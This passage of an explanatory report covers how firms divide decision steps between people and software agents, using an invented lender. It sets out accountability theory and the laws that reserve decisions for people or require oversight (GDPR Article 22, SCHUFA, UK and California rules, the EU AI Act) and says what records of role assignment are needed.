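# Assigning roles to people and software agents in automated decisions, and recording who held them

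## What a role is in an automated decision, and why the record must show who held it

Lenders, insurers, employers and trading firms now make many decisions in steps divided between people and computer programs. For a loan application, one program may gather the documents, another may estimate the risk, and a person or a program may make the final decision. Each participant has a role, such as underwriter, reviewer or operator. The firm needs to record who or what held each role so that a supervisor, such as a financial regulator or a data protection authority, can later find out who decided a case and who is accountable for it.

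Ordinary business records often don't show who held a role. When a lender approves a loan, a field in its database changes from "pending" to "approved", with a time beside it. The entry is the same whether an underwriter studied the file and accepted the risk, a rule approved every applicant above a certain score, or a software agent approved the loan. (A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions within a task someone has given it. Today it usually runs on a language model.) A user name beside the entry helps only if the name belongs to one participant and the reader knows whether that participant is a person.

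The difficulty is older than language models. Molka, Gilani and Zeng, in *Dotted Chart and Control-Flow Analysis for a Loan Application Process*, examined a real log from a Dutch lender, with about 262,000 events from 13,087 applications between October 2011 and March 2012. The log identified whoever performed each step by number. The analysts noticed that number 112 was active around the clock, seven days a week, and concluded that it "must therefore be the system". They were surely right, but 112 also appears on three of the 2,246 approvals, nearly all of which were logged under six other numbers. A program may have approved those three loans by itself, or an employee's decision may have been logged under the system's account. The bank's staff presumably knew which, but a supervisor, as an outsider, would have to ask.

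Firms that use software agents often make it harder to tell who held a role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) summarises a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 43% said their organisations run agents on shared service accounts, and 31% said agents can operate under a human user's identity. If an agent acts under an employee's identity when it approves something, the approval is logged under the employee's name. The survey's headline figure, that 68% cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity, needs more caution. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the wording as "very clearly", so the 68% may include firms that can tell reasonably well. The company that paid for the survey and helped write its questions also sells identity management for agents.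 *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, proposed a project to separate agent identities from human ones and link agents to specific users, but left open how to bind an agent's action back to a human authorisation.

### An invented lender

In this hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A software intake agent gathers the documents, and a statistical model scores each application for the risk that the applicant will not repay. Fixed rules based on the score then approve 6,500 applications without anyone looking at them.

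The other 3,500 go to seven underwriters, the people who accept or refuse the risk. A second software agent, the drafting agent, recommends a decision on each case and proposes declining 1,500 of them. An underwriter can follow the recommendation or override it, which means changing the program's output. The rules therefore only approve cases, and every refusal goes through an underwriter. This is a sensible design because European data protection law restricts significant decisions that programs make alone. A reviewer examines a sample of cases after the decisions have taken effect. An operator watches the system and can stop it, but does not decide individual cases.

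Each underwriter has 120 hours for this work and 500 cases a month, an average of 14.4 minutes per case. In that time, the underwriter has to read the documents, the score and the recommendation, reach a view, and record whatever the lender wants recorded.

The lender's *decision pipeline* is the ordered series of steps that turns an application into a decision. An *actor* is any person or program that performs a step. A *role* is a named function in the pipeline, with its own tasks, powers and limits. It exists independently of whoever fills it, so the lender still has the role of underwriter on a day when all seven underwriters are off sick. *Role assignment* means giving a role to a particular actor for a stated scope and period. *Authority* covers what an actor in a role may decide, up to what limit, and who gave that permission.

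European banks already work with a similar notion of authority. According to *Loan Origination and Monitoring Insights 0.2* (2020), a summary by the consultancy EY, the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s lending guidelines require lenders to define each decision-maker's powers and limitations and, where relevant, to put time limits on those powers. The EBA's *Explanatory note on guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* adds that the guidelines set governance requirements for automated models in credit decisions.

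Keeping roles separate from the actors who fill them lets different organisations use the same workflow unchanged. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes software that defines roles independently of any workflow and looks up the right person or group when a decision comes up, for example a manager in the relevant reporting line. Anyone who later investigates a payment needs a record of that lookup to find out which manager approved it, because the workflow's definition shows only that *a manager* approves such payments.

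### Performing a step, having authority over it, answering for it

A traditional underwriter reads the file, makes the decision, and has to explain it if the loan goes bad. Automating the decision separates these roles. The drafting agent may do most of the analysis behind a refusal, but it has no authority to refuse anyone. The approval rules have that authority because somebody at the lender granted it by setting the threshold score. Neither the agent nor the rules can be held accountable, so each step also needs an *accountable person*, who must explain the step and bear the consequences, whoever or whatever performed it.

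Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, distinguish performing from deciding in software teams. In their framework, an agent that carries out a change does not thereby gain authority to accept the risk that remains. They also caution against inferring authority from the number of sign-offs. One person may be able to overrule several approvers, while a safety officer whose consent nobody can waive has real authority over the affected changes. The framework is theoretical and has not yet been tested, but the distinction also applies to lending. If the drafting agent's account has permission to write "approved" in the database, the agent has technical access, but that permission is not evidence that it has authority.

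Programs cannot answer for their conduct, partly for legal reasons. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, traces many of the legal problems around AI in part to its lack of legal personality, the status that lets a person or a company hold duties and be sued. The paper discusses granting AI this status as a radical option but does not propose it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* has the same starting point. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the final statement of July 2026, AI systems cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others.

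An older version of this idea circulates online as a page from a 1979 IBM training course, which says that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore must never make a management decision. Willison, in *A computer can never be held accountable*, tried to trace the page and learned that a flood had destroyed the original and that IBM could not find a copy in its archives. The page's conclusion does not follow from its premise. The invented lender uses rules to make 6,500 decisions a month, and a person can be held accountable for those rules.

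Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people can monitor software more closely than they monitor employees, and correct it far more invasively, up to replacing every copy. Software can't be punished socially, but Masley regards such punishment as only a means to an end. This is a good argument for recording exactly which program acted, since nobody can correct a program they cannot identify. But a person must still be accountable. A lender that withdraws a faulty drafting agent protects later applicants, but those the lender has already refused still need someone who can explain why the agent had that job.

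### What it takes to hold someone to account

The standard account of accountability comes from public administration research. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

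Scholars disagreed over whether the definition should include the last condition, that the actor may face consequences. Bovens kept it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it.

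The drafting agent does not meet all of these conditions. It can produce a fluent justification for a refusal, and an inspector could type questions to it and get replies. But it has no obligation to anyone, and it cannot face consequences in Bovens's sense. The forum can weigh the agent's text as evidence, but the account has to come from a person or an organisation.

Bovens discussed the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens thought the individual approach the most morally adequate for judgement and penalties, because it treats a director who ordered secret accounts differently from a statistician who merely processed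 the data. This approach also requires more of the records than the others do.

A supervisor can fine the lender without knowing what each underwriter or program did, and Bovens noted that holding the organisation to account spares the forum the trouble of identifying individuals. But the lender still needs that information to find and repair the fault and to treat its staff fairly. An underwriter who accepted a bad recommendation without proper scrutiny and a manager who allowed 14.4 minutes a case contributed to the same wrong refusal in different ways. If the record names only the underwriter, the underwriter takes all the blame.

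### What the records have to cover

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from Bovens's relationship and works out what an organisation would have to record to make such an account possible. It proposes *reviewability*, under which the organisation should keep technical and organisational records at every stage so that others can assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. The stages run from commissioning the system, through building the model and making decisions with it, to later investigation.

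The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. One of its principles is about roles: a nominated decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to borrow this method of review, without imposing public-law standards on private firms, because much of it requires no understanding of how a model works inside.

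Cobbe and colleagues argue against relying on explanations of the model because the model is only one part of the process, and faults often start elsewhere. Suppose the invented lender refuses a creditworthy applicant. An explanation of the score might correctly report that low income counted against the application, but it would not show that the intake agent had missed a payslip or that the underwriter had accepted the drafting agent's recommendation without opening the file. Cobbe and colleagues call one source of such gaps *unwitting opacity*, where nobody records the human steps because nobody thinks they will matter. They also argue that an incomplete record can lead people to put blame in the wrong place, and that a description of the official procedure cannot replace a record of what people and programs did. Their paper proposes a framework but does not report a trial of it.

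In software development, *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) compared four vendors' documentation and seven providers' terms across nine workflow events, such as approving a change to a program. The records of these events show that an action occurred, but none shows that anybody performed a check. Approval records lacked evidence of checks long before agents existed, so the study does not attribute the gap to agents. The trade publication TechTarget similarly distinguishes an audit trail of what happened from a "decision trail", which also preserves what the human reviewer saw, what they accepted or rejected, and who owned the result.

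Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because too much information can obscure the relevant facts. A firm can overwhelm an investigator with logs, either deliberately or because it never considered what the investigator needed. Extensive records are also expensive to store and expose the private affairs of the people the decisions concern. Cobbe and colleagues argue that firms should keep records that are accurate, proportionate, relevant to the particular relationship of accountability, and comprehensible to the forum that will read them.

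Those criteria leave much to judgement. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) offer a more precise test. A system is transparent *to a role* to the degree that it can answer the questions people in that role may legitimately ask. They demonstrated the test on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. The lender should therefore begin with the questions. An applicant may want to know whether a person made the refusal, and a supervisor may want to know who had authority to make it. A complete log of the intake agent's file transfers might answer neither question.

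The form of the record also depends on how it reaches the supervisor. Firms file some records with a regulator, on a schedule or after a certain event, in a format the regulator sets. They keep others on their own premises for inspection and produce them when a regulator orders it, a court case requires it, or a person uses a legal right of access. If a filing form has one box for the decision-maker, which accepts only a person's name, the invented lender must name somebody for 6,500 approvals that no person made. The lender can choose the fields in a record it keeps for inspection, but it may not discover what is missing until somebody asks for the record, perhaps years later, when the underwriter has left and a newer program has replaced the drafting agent.

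For the lender, the basic unit is the *decision record*, which covers one decision, with its actors, roles, inputs, actions and times. The lender also needs an *assignment register*, a dated list of which actor held which role, with what authority and under which accountable person. With both, an inspector can start from the word "approved" beside a March application and find the actor that wrote it, the role that actor held that day, and the person who has to explain it.

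## Steps that the law reserves for a person

Before the invented lender divides its work between people and programs, it must find out which steps it can't legally give to a program. Some laws restrict decisions that a program makes alone, which gives firms a reason to involve a person. Others require a firm to appoint people to oversee a system, or allow only a licensed professional to make a particular decision. A few treat a program's output as the decision of a named official. Most of the lender's difficulty comes from the 1,500 refusals that the drafting agent proposes each month.

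### Decisions that a program makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if no applicant objects.

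Article 22 has three exceptions. A program may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

This creates two roles for people. A person who takes part before the decision takes effect can keep it outside Article 22. A person who intervenes afterwards, at the applicant's request, is a safeguard for a decision that a program made alone. The lender's underwriters are meant to fill the first role. Its reviewer fills neither role, because the reviewer only samples cases afterwards and does not respond to applicants.

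The person in the first role has to actually consider the decision. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". If an underwriter confirms every proposed refusal without considering it, the decisions are still solely automated.

Article 22 can also apply to favourable decisions. An approved loan changes the applicant's legal position, so the article probably covers the 6,500 approvals that the lender's rules produce each month. The lender can try to rely on the contract exception, but it then needs somebody who can intervene, for instance when an applicant gets a smaller loan than they asked for. Sending every refusal to an underwriter therefore reduces the lender's legal exposure but does not remove it.

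Regulators enforce the rule. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, summarises the largest example here in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

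### When a recommendation may already be the decision

A lender might suppose that Article 22 cannot apply to the drafting agent, because the agent only recommends. The leading judgment on this point, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), makes that less safe than it sounds. (CJEU is the usual abbreviation for the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers mostly call the case SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved.)

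SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

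The court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court held can include a calculated probability of repayment. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which the court accepted because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this condition, the court relied on the German judges' finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. Where a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

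The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have one.

The case for applying this to the drafting agent is fairly direct. A recommendation to refuse is closer to the outcome than a score is, and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, reads the judgment as covering preparatory steps. SCHUFA argued unsuccessfully that somebody else had the final word. If the underwriters refuse nearly everyone whom the agent proposes to refuse, that is the same pattern that, according to the law firm TLT, led the court to find strong reliance.

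However, the court was dealing with three parties and tied its reasoning to "circumstances such as those at issue". The invented lender holds the score, the recommendation and the file, so an applicant can get the whole explanation from the lender and the gap does not arise. The German court's question also assumed that the bank drew strongly on the score, so the judges did not have to consider how much work by a bank employee would have changed the result. And if any influential recommendation counted as a decision, a lender with careful underwriters could still be in breach, which would give the word "solely" little effect.

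When the lender runs the agent itself, the arguments against applying SCHUFA seem stronger, but only if the underwriters examine the cases. If they don't, the refusals are solely automated even without SCHUFA. The two approaches give different results when underwriters examine each case properly but still agree almost every time because the agent's recommendations are good. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would find strong reliance on the agent, while one that looked at what the underwriters did would find that people made the decisions. The lender can't control which approach a court takes, so it needs evidence that the underwriters examined the cases, as well as the number of overrides.

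The answer could change if an outside company supplied the recommendations. A supplier that decided for itself how to produce them, as SCHUFA did with its scores, would be much closer to SCHUFA's position in the judgment than one that merely processed data on the lender's instructions.

If the recommendation counted as the decision, the lender would need an exception for all 1,500 cases. It would struggle to rely on the contract exception, because a firm with seven underwriters can hardly argue that only a program could decide. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing this obstacle as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automation could then count as necessary even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text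 among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

The existing Article 22 applies until the reform is finished. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the institutions could start negotiating.

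For consumer loans, the word "solely" may now matter less. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention, including a right to request a review of the decision, whenever assessing their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Applicants could use this right even if an underwriter refused them after reading the agent's recommendation.

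### What a person has to do for a decision to count as theirs

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. New Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that it is not retroactive. A lender therefore has to know the date of a decision to tell which rule applied.

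Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A program may make such a decision, with two main restrictions. Tight conditions apply if the decision uses even some special category data, such as information about health or religion. The firm also cannot rely on a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interest, which covers purposes the law has approved in advance. Otherwise the firm must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

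So a British version of the invented lender could let the drafting agent refuse all 1,500 applicants by itself, if the lender met these requirements. The law would require a person to be available for challenges, but not an underwriter for each refusal. The lender would still have to be careful with bank statements, which can reveal a medical condition or donations to a church.

The law enforcement version of the same test, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, counts only adverse effects as significant. The general test for private firms has no such limit, so automated approvals may need the safeguards too. Under both versions, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation, under either version, what does or does not count as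 meaningful involvement.

Until ministers do so, the most detailed account of the test comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance with five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) An underwriter at the invented lender would meet some of them more easily than others:

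| What the person should do or have | The underwriter handling a proposed refusal |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Met, if no refusal goes out before the underwriter acts |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Met, since the underwriter can override the agent |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Depends on the authority the lender has granted, including any limits on overrides |
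| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Unknown from the job title; the lender needs training records |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | The hardest to show; 14.4 minutes a case allows some reading but does not prove it |

The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. At the invented lender, this means that the work of the reviewer, the operator and whoever set the approval threshold does not make the decision "human". Under the draft, firms should also record how the person was involved. A database field reading "declined by underwriter" would hardly be enough.

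Not every automatic result is a decision. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO regards the shop's owner as having made the decision and the till as only applying it. A lettings platform makes a decision about a person when it analyses their rental history and behaviour and then blocks a lease. The lender's approval rules are closer to the lettings platform's case because, although a fixed threshold is a simple rule like the shop's, the lender applies it to a score that evaluates each applicant.

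The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and lists the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance forthcoming. The draft will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. For that code, the regulator took evidence on AI agents until 20 November, including on logging and on who counts as the controller, the organisation responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A firm designing its records now can take the five criteria as a good indication of what the regulator will ask, though the details are likely to change.

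Firms often misjudge whether a person is making the decision. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises an ICO report on recruitment that drew on evidence from more than 30 employers who took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the regulator found that often no person was meaningfully involved and the tools were in effect deciding about candidates. Because the employers volunteered, the report cannot show how common this is among employers in general, but it suggests that a firm's own description of a tool is weak evidence of whether a person decides.

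California has written its test into regulations, with duties on automated decision-making technology applying from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three requirements:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
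- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's test is close to the British draft but requires less technical knowledge. An underwriter who can interpret a score correctly without understanding the model's logic is more likely to pass it. The regulations count lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of what a lender holds on its borrowers. The test may therefore matter more to a Californian lender when it hires underwriters than when they assess loans.

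### Duties to appoint an overseer

The laws discussed so far depend on whether a person took part in a decision, but the EU's AI Act requires firms to appoint somebody for high-risk systems, whether or not the system decides alone. High-risk systems include those intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The lender's statistical model would almost certainly count as high-risk. The drafting agent probably would too, because its recommendation includes an assessment of whether the applicant can repay.

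Two articles cover human oversight. Article 14 governs the system's design, which is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a program recommends.

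Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If the lender names a well-trained manager as overseer, that manager still does not qualify without the authority to stop the agent. The lender must also give the overseer time to monitor the agent, as part of the necessary support.

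The Act does not generally require this overseer to approve each decision. The lender could divide oversight so that underwriters can disregard or reverse individual recommendations and the operator can stop the system when it malfunctions. It would then need to show that somebody covers each of the abilities in Article 14, and who was on duty when. The AI Act uses "operator" to mean providers, deployers, importers and others, so if a file lists only an "operator", the word could mean the employee watching the screen or the entire company.

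Article 14(5) is stricter but applies only to systems that identify people remotely by biometrics, such as their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it, each with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate. The two-person check does not apply to loans. Where it does apply, records need more than two names beside a match, because the names do not show that the second person checked it separately.

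None of these duties binds the lender yet. They were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission wanted to tie the start to the availability of support such as technical standards. Legislators set fixed dates instead. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act's logging duties are separate from the appointment of overseers.

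### Decisions reserved for licensed professionals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review requests for treatment. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

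Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide federal health cover mainly to people over 65, has a similar federal rule. If an insurer expects to refuse a request wholly or partly on medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review it before the insurer issues the decision. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and expertise appropriate to the service. A licensed dermatologist, for example, would also need relevant expertise to review a request for more time in a rehabilitation unit.

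The two rules create slightly different roles. Under the Californian law the professional makes the determination, while the federal rule requires a professional to review the insurer's decision before it goes out. Under either rule, an insurer must be able to show who the professional was, when they reviewed the case, what licence they held on that date, and how their expertise matched the case. Neither rule sets a minimum review time, so a record could contain all of this and still leave open whether the professional read the file.

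Like the invented lender's design, these rules concentrate human judgement on refusals. That makes sense where a wrong refusal does most of the harm to the applicant. In lending, though, a wrong approval can also harm applicants by leaving them with a debt they can't repay.

Mortgage lending in the United States does have a licensing law, the federal SAFE Act of 2008, but it reserves a different step. Individuals who take applications for home loans and offer or negotiate terms for pay need a state licence or, if they work for a federally regulated bank, a federal registration. Each person has a unique number in a national register. To get a state licence, they must undergo a background check, take at least 20 hours of approved education and pass a test.

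An underwriter employed by a lender generally needs no such licence if they work under the supervision of someone who holds one, or who is exempt from needing one. An underwriter working as an independent contractor does. The Act therefore regulates the person who deals with the borrower more closely than the person who accepts the risk. A licence number on a mortgage file identifies the first, and an investigator who took it for the decision-maker's number could easily question the wrong employee. (Federal mortgage insurance has a separate rule against refusing a borrower on a scorecard alone.)

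The Act also defines a loan originator as an individual, so a software agent cannot obtain a licence. The consequences are less clear if an agent negotiates terms with a borrower by itself. A regulator could treat this as unlicensed origination and hold the lender responsible, but the lender could reply that no individual had done anything that needed a licence. A cautious lender would have a licensed person negotiate and let the agent prepare the figures.

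If the invented lender's 10,000 applications are for ordinary consumer loans, none of these professional rules applies to its 1,500 proposed refusals. European law may give the lender strong reasons to involve a person in each refusal, but that person does not need a licence. The lender has to decide for itself what qualifies someone as an underwriter and show that the seven people it chose meet that standard.

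### A program's output as an official's decision

Australian law can attribute a decision to a person without requiring that person to take part in it. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions. The minister "is taken to have" made whatever the program decides under the arrangement. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for the head of the responsible department. Lawyers call these deeming provisions because they deem something to be true regardless of the facts.

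A deeming provision treats a program's output as the decision of the official to whom a statute gives the power. Without it, somebody could argue that the output was not an exercise of that power. The role already exists, and whoever holds the office qualifies. To rely on the provision, the government has to show that the law covers that kind of decision, that the official made the arrangement for using the program, and that the program operated under it, but not that the official knew about the case.

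As a result, a record can be legally correct but factually misleading. An entry that names only the minister as decision-maker identifies who holds the authority but omits the program that performed the step, so nobody can trace a fault in the program. The Migration Act allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision where the program was not functioning correctly, but that is hard to do without knowing which decisions the program made.

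The law is less settled where there is no deeming provision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had asked the Australian tax office to waive interest on a large debt. An official entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. The letter offered to accept a lump sum and stated that the figure included the interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office then demanded further interest, saying that it had never decided to waive the interest and had sent the letter in error.

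The Federal Court's appeal bench ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was a sufficient outward expression, but the official had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that what had happened should be judged by its outward signs and their context. An agency should not be able to send someone a formal letter and later avoid being bound by it by pointing to what was in an employee's mind. The majority's test could also leave people affected by a fully automated system with nothing to challenge. If a decision always needs a mental process, such a system makes no decisions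 unless a statute deems otherwise. In the majority's favour, the official in this case had the power to decide but had not used it, and if every misworded template were binding, a tax debt could be waived by a typing error.

In SCHUFA, a number that a program calculated was a decision although no person had considered it, whereas in *Pintarich* a signed-off letter was not a decision because no person had considered it. The courts were reading laws with different purposes. Data protection law is concerned with the effect on the person, while the Australian case was about whether an official had exercised a statutory power. The word "decision" in a record therefore has no single legal meaning across the places where a firm or agency might have to produce that record.

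The invented lender is a private company, so *Pintarich* would not govern its refusals, but a similar situation could arise there. A fault could send an applicant the agent's draft refusal before an underwriter has opened the case. Under Article 22, that letter may well be an automated decision, even if the lender believes it has not decided anything yet. To establish what happened, the lender needs to record separately when the agent made its recommendation, when the underwriter decided and when the letter went out.

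## Choosing between a person and a program for the other steps

The law settles only a few of the invented lender's steps. Apart from the 1,500 proposed refusals, the lender can choose who or what gathers the documents, scores the applicants, approves the safer ones and checks the results. It can make those choices in this order:

1. List the steps, including those that look clerical.
2. Work out what an error at each step costs, who bears the cost, and whether anyone can undo it.
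3. Compare how accurately the available people and programs perform the step.
4. Check that the lender has enough people for all the reviewing it plans.
5. Fix the rule that sends a case from a program to a person, and the fallback for when either is unavailable.

An accuracy figure means little until the lender knows what each kind of error costs. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, tested a credit-risk model on 56,311 loans made in 2018 through the US platform Lending Club. The model classified about 65% of them correctly. Just under 16% of the loans defaulted, so predicting that everybody would repay would have been right for 84%, but it would have missed every default. Tiwari's model flags anyone whose estimated chance of default is 23% or more. That threshold would make sense for a lender that refused everyone flagged if a default cost about 3.3 times what a good loan earns, because at 23%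 the expected loss (0.23 × 3.3) then roughly equals the expected gain (0.77 × 1).

That sum leaves out the applicant and treats all errors as equally hard to undo. If the intake agent misses a payslip, an underwriter who notices can fix the file in a minute. If nobody notices until after the refusal, the lender can still reverse its decision, but the applicant may have lost the car or the flat by then. A wrong approval is often harder to undo, because the borrower has spent the money.

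### Three ways to divide a step

Under full automation, a program performs the step and its output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. This is cheap and fast. It suits steps where errors are small or easy to reverse and the lender soon learns which outputs were wrong. Its main weakness is that a program repeats an error in every similar case until somebody notices.

In automation with referral, a program settles most cases and sends the rest to a person, as the lender's approval rules do. People spend their time on the cases that seem to need it, but an error that the program makes with confidence is never referred to them. The reviewer's sample therefore has to include cases that the rules approved.

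In the third arrangement, a person decides every case with a program's advice, as the underwriters do with the drafting agent. The person may know something the program does not, and can take responsibility for the decision. But every case takes staff time, and people may simply defer to the advice.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a finer scale, with five roles for an agent's user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On this view, autonomy is a choice separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

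| User's role | What the user does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Can request changes, but may have no way to take over |
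| Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Can approve or reject when the agent asks |
| Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

Role labels such as "operator" have no fixed meaning. In Feng and colleagues' framework, the operator directs the work. The invented lender's operator decides no cases and is closest to their *observer*, at the opposite end of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such frameworks, includes one in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use them for the user. The user can also be another AI agent, so the word "approver" in a log doesn't establish that a person approved anything.

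*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to grade a firm's own agents and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many lower-stakes decisions. They favour having the user direct the agent, as an operator, in high-stakes work that needs expertise or where a lack of involvement could have legal consequences. By their reasoning, an underwriter who only confirms finished refusals is an approver in work that needs an operator. The lender could bring the job closer to the operator role by having underwriters read the file before asking the agent for help, but this would take longer.

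### Comparing people and programs on accuracy

The best experimental evidence from lending predates language-model agents. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a top-ten car lender in the United States that launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, each with an equal chance of going to the machine or a person, and about 140,000 became loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and were 6.8% (1.6 percentage points) less likely to default. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher.

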